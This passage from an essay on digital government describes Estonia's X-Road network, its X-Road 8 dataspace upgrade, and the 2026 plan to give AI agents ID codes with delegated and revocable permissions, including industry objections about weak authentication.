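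X-Road and eDelivery cannot communicate directly, so they need gateways between them. One gateway is not enough, because AS4 lets each network implement some features differently. Estonia therefore keeps X-Road for domestic use and pays for gateways to translate cross-border messages, much like the firm in the toy model that stays on a local protocol.

### X-Road 8 and other people's specifications

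NIIS decided that adding more gateways was not a long-term solution. In *X-Road 8 “Spaceship” is cleared for launch!* (Kivimäki, 2026), the institute describes a new version, planned for the week of 14 December 2026, that adds protocols for "dataspaces", which are networks where organisations share data under common rules about access and use. Other organisations develop these protocols, and X-Road 8 runs them with software from an open-source project hosted by the Eclipse Foundation.

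The new protocols let a data owner set conditions. With X-Road 7, the business register can either grant or refuse the bank's request. With X-Road 8, it could offer the names of signatories on condition that the bank uses them only to assess this loan. The software can record that agreement, but the register would still depend largely on the bank to honor it.

X-Road 8 also gives each member a W3C-format digital credential that proves its membership. Other trusted parties could issue further credentials, for instance to show that a member's server has passed a security check. A similar credential could hold an AI agent's test results, but nobody has announced one for X-Road.

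Existing users lose little by the change, because messages between members keep their old format and a bank, for example, does not have to rewrite its software. Neither of the two beta versions released before the launch contained the dataspace features, so those features have had less public testing than the rest. Connections to at least one dataspace that does not use X-Road are still on the road map. The new protocols also differ from AS4, so Estonia will still need gateways to eDelivery.

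Estonia, Finland and Iceland give up some control in return. NIIS expected this in 2023, when it wrote that it could suggest changes to the new specifications but no longer decide alone. It thought its members' needs were unlikely to differ much from everyone else's. That seems optimistic, since a small state usually joins a standards effort because some of its needs differ. But sole control wasn't worth much, since nobody else implemented the protocol and NIIS had received few outside contributions to its code.

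NIIS's *X-Road Recognised as a High-Potential Interoperability Solution by the Interoperable Europe Board* reports that an EU board selected X-Road as a candidate for an official label. A label would help X-Road's reputation, but it would not make it the system member states use to exchange documents.

### From chat assistants to an agent code

Estonia's first network of public-sector assistants was Bürokratt, whose name combines "bureaucrat" with *kratt*, a creature in Estonian folklore that works for its master. People were meant to be able to ask any agency's assistant a question and have it passed to the right agency's assistant. Estonia and Finland discussed linking Bürokratt with AuroraAI, a Finnish programme that ended in 2022. Bürokratt's early assistants answered questions and handed difficult ones to staff. They did not need much authority because they were not filing applications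 for anyone.

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says that a person, company or organisation could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting up to a financial limit. The payment mandates that Google had announced nine months earlier also include a spending limit.

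In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explained that Estonia aimed to extend its existing systems for identity and delegation to AI agents without making them legal persons. He was correcting some foreign headlines that had announced Estonia was giving rights to AI.

*Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026), by economy minister Liina Vahtras, made the case for registration in September, and its title suggests that companies were meant to benefit. By late October, the plan had narrowed. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, so a company such as a café chain could not register its purchasing agent. The government would see how that worked before going further.

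Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft incomplete and contradictory. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. For example, a resident might register an agent to apply for a building permit, and the city would use the agent's code to identify it as hers. Unless the agent also had to prove that it held a secret key, a thief who learned the code could apply in her name. Ansper wanted authentication and signatures as strong as those of an Estonian ID card.

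The government allowed 12 days for comments, according to Delovye Vedomosti (2026), an Estonian business newspaper. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, and parliament still has to pass it. Critics quoted by Delovye Vedomosti called the plan a publicity stunt. That is too harsh, because a city needs to know whether it is dealing with Mari or her software. But Ansper's objection is serious enough that the code should not go into use until it is answered.

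Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on how a public service can check an agent's authority. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists a budget of €1 million for the project and a schedule from May 2026 to April 2028. The project treats permission to read data, submit an application and sign it separately. For example, an agent might be allowed to read the land register but not to submit an application, and the user might still have to sign the application personally. RIA also wants to be able to withdraw an agent's permission and trace what it did.

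| Part of the system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| X-Road, electronic identity and digital signatures | In daily use |
| Pääsuke, which manages and checks people's rights to represent others | In use in connected services |
| RIA's rules for checking agents | In development, with a pilot to come |
| Agent code for individuals | Bill approved by the cabinet |
| Agent code for companies | Postponed |

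Estonia is therefore ahead of Singapore in one respect, because Singapore's government has not committed to a public registry. But Estonia is not yet ahead in anything an agent can use. RIA says Estonia's public services could come to depend on foreign proprietary systems if the country doesn't have its own trust layer. Yet an agent Mari buys will most likely come from a foreign company, so RIA will have to either persuade that company to support Estonia's checks or build on checks the company already supports.

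### Known members and unknown agents

X-Road treats requests from the bank's employees and its AI agents the same way. The bank's server signs both with the same key, and the bank is responsible for both. For agents that work inside a member organisation, Estonia therefore already has much of what the coffee order lacks.

| | Bank and register on X-Road | Café chain and exporter on the open internet |
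|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Organisations that the operator has registered | Anyone with a domain name |
| Agreement beforehand | A contract for the service | Perhaps none |
| What the parties exchange | A request to a service with a known format | An open-ended negotiation |
| Who can exclude a bad participant | The operator, for the whole network | Each company, for itself |
| Where a dispute goes | Usually an Estonian court | Possibly either country's courts |

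The left-hand column shows why X-Road's technology can be fairly simple. A bank's signature is useful to the register because the register already knows the bank, has a contract with it and can take it to court. The same signature from an unknown company abroad would be much less useful, as is the case with a signed agent card. Copying the security servers would not create a contract or a way to enforce it in court.

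Some of X-Road's practices would still help parties that don't know each other. The café chain and the exporter could each sign and log every offer, and include in it a hash of the offer they were answering. If their agents later disagreed about whether the order was for 500 or 5,000 kilograms, both companies would have the same evidence. They wouldn't need to join a common network, but they would have to agree on the format.

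A member organisation could also vouch for outside agents. A bank might check a customer's agent, sign its requests on X-Road and accept responsibility for them, within limits the customer had set. That would bring Mari's agent under existing rules. The bank would want to be paid for the risk, and it would probably refuse agents whose makers it could not hold to account. The Vietnamese exporter would need a similar organisation in Vietnam, and an agreement between the two countries that gave that organisation's assurances some legal force.
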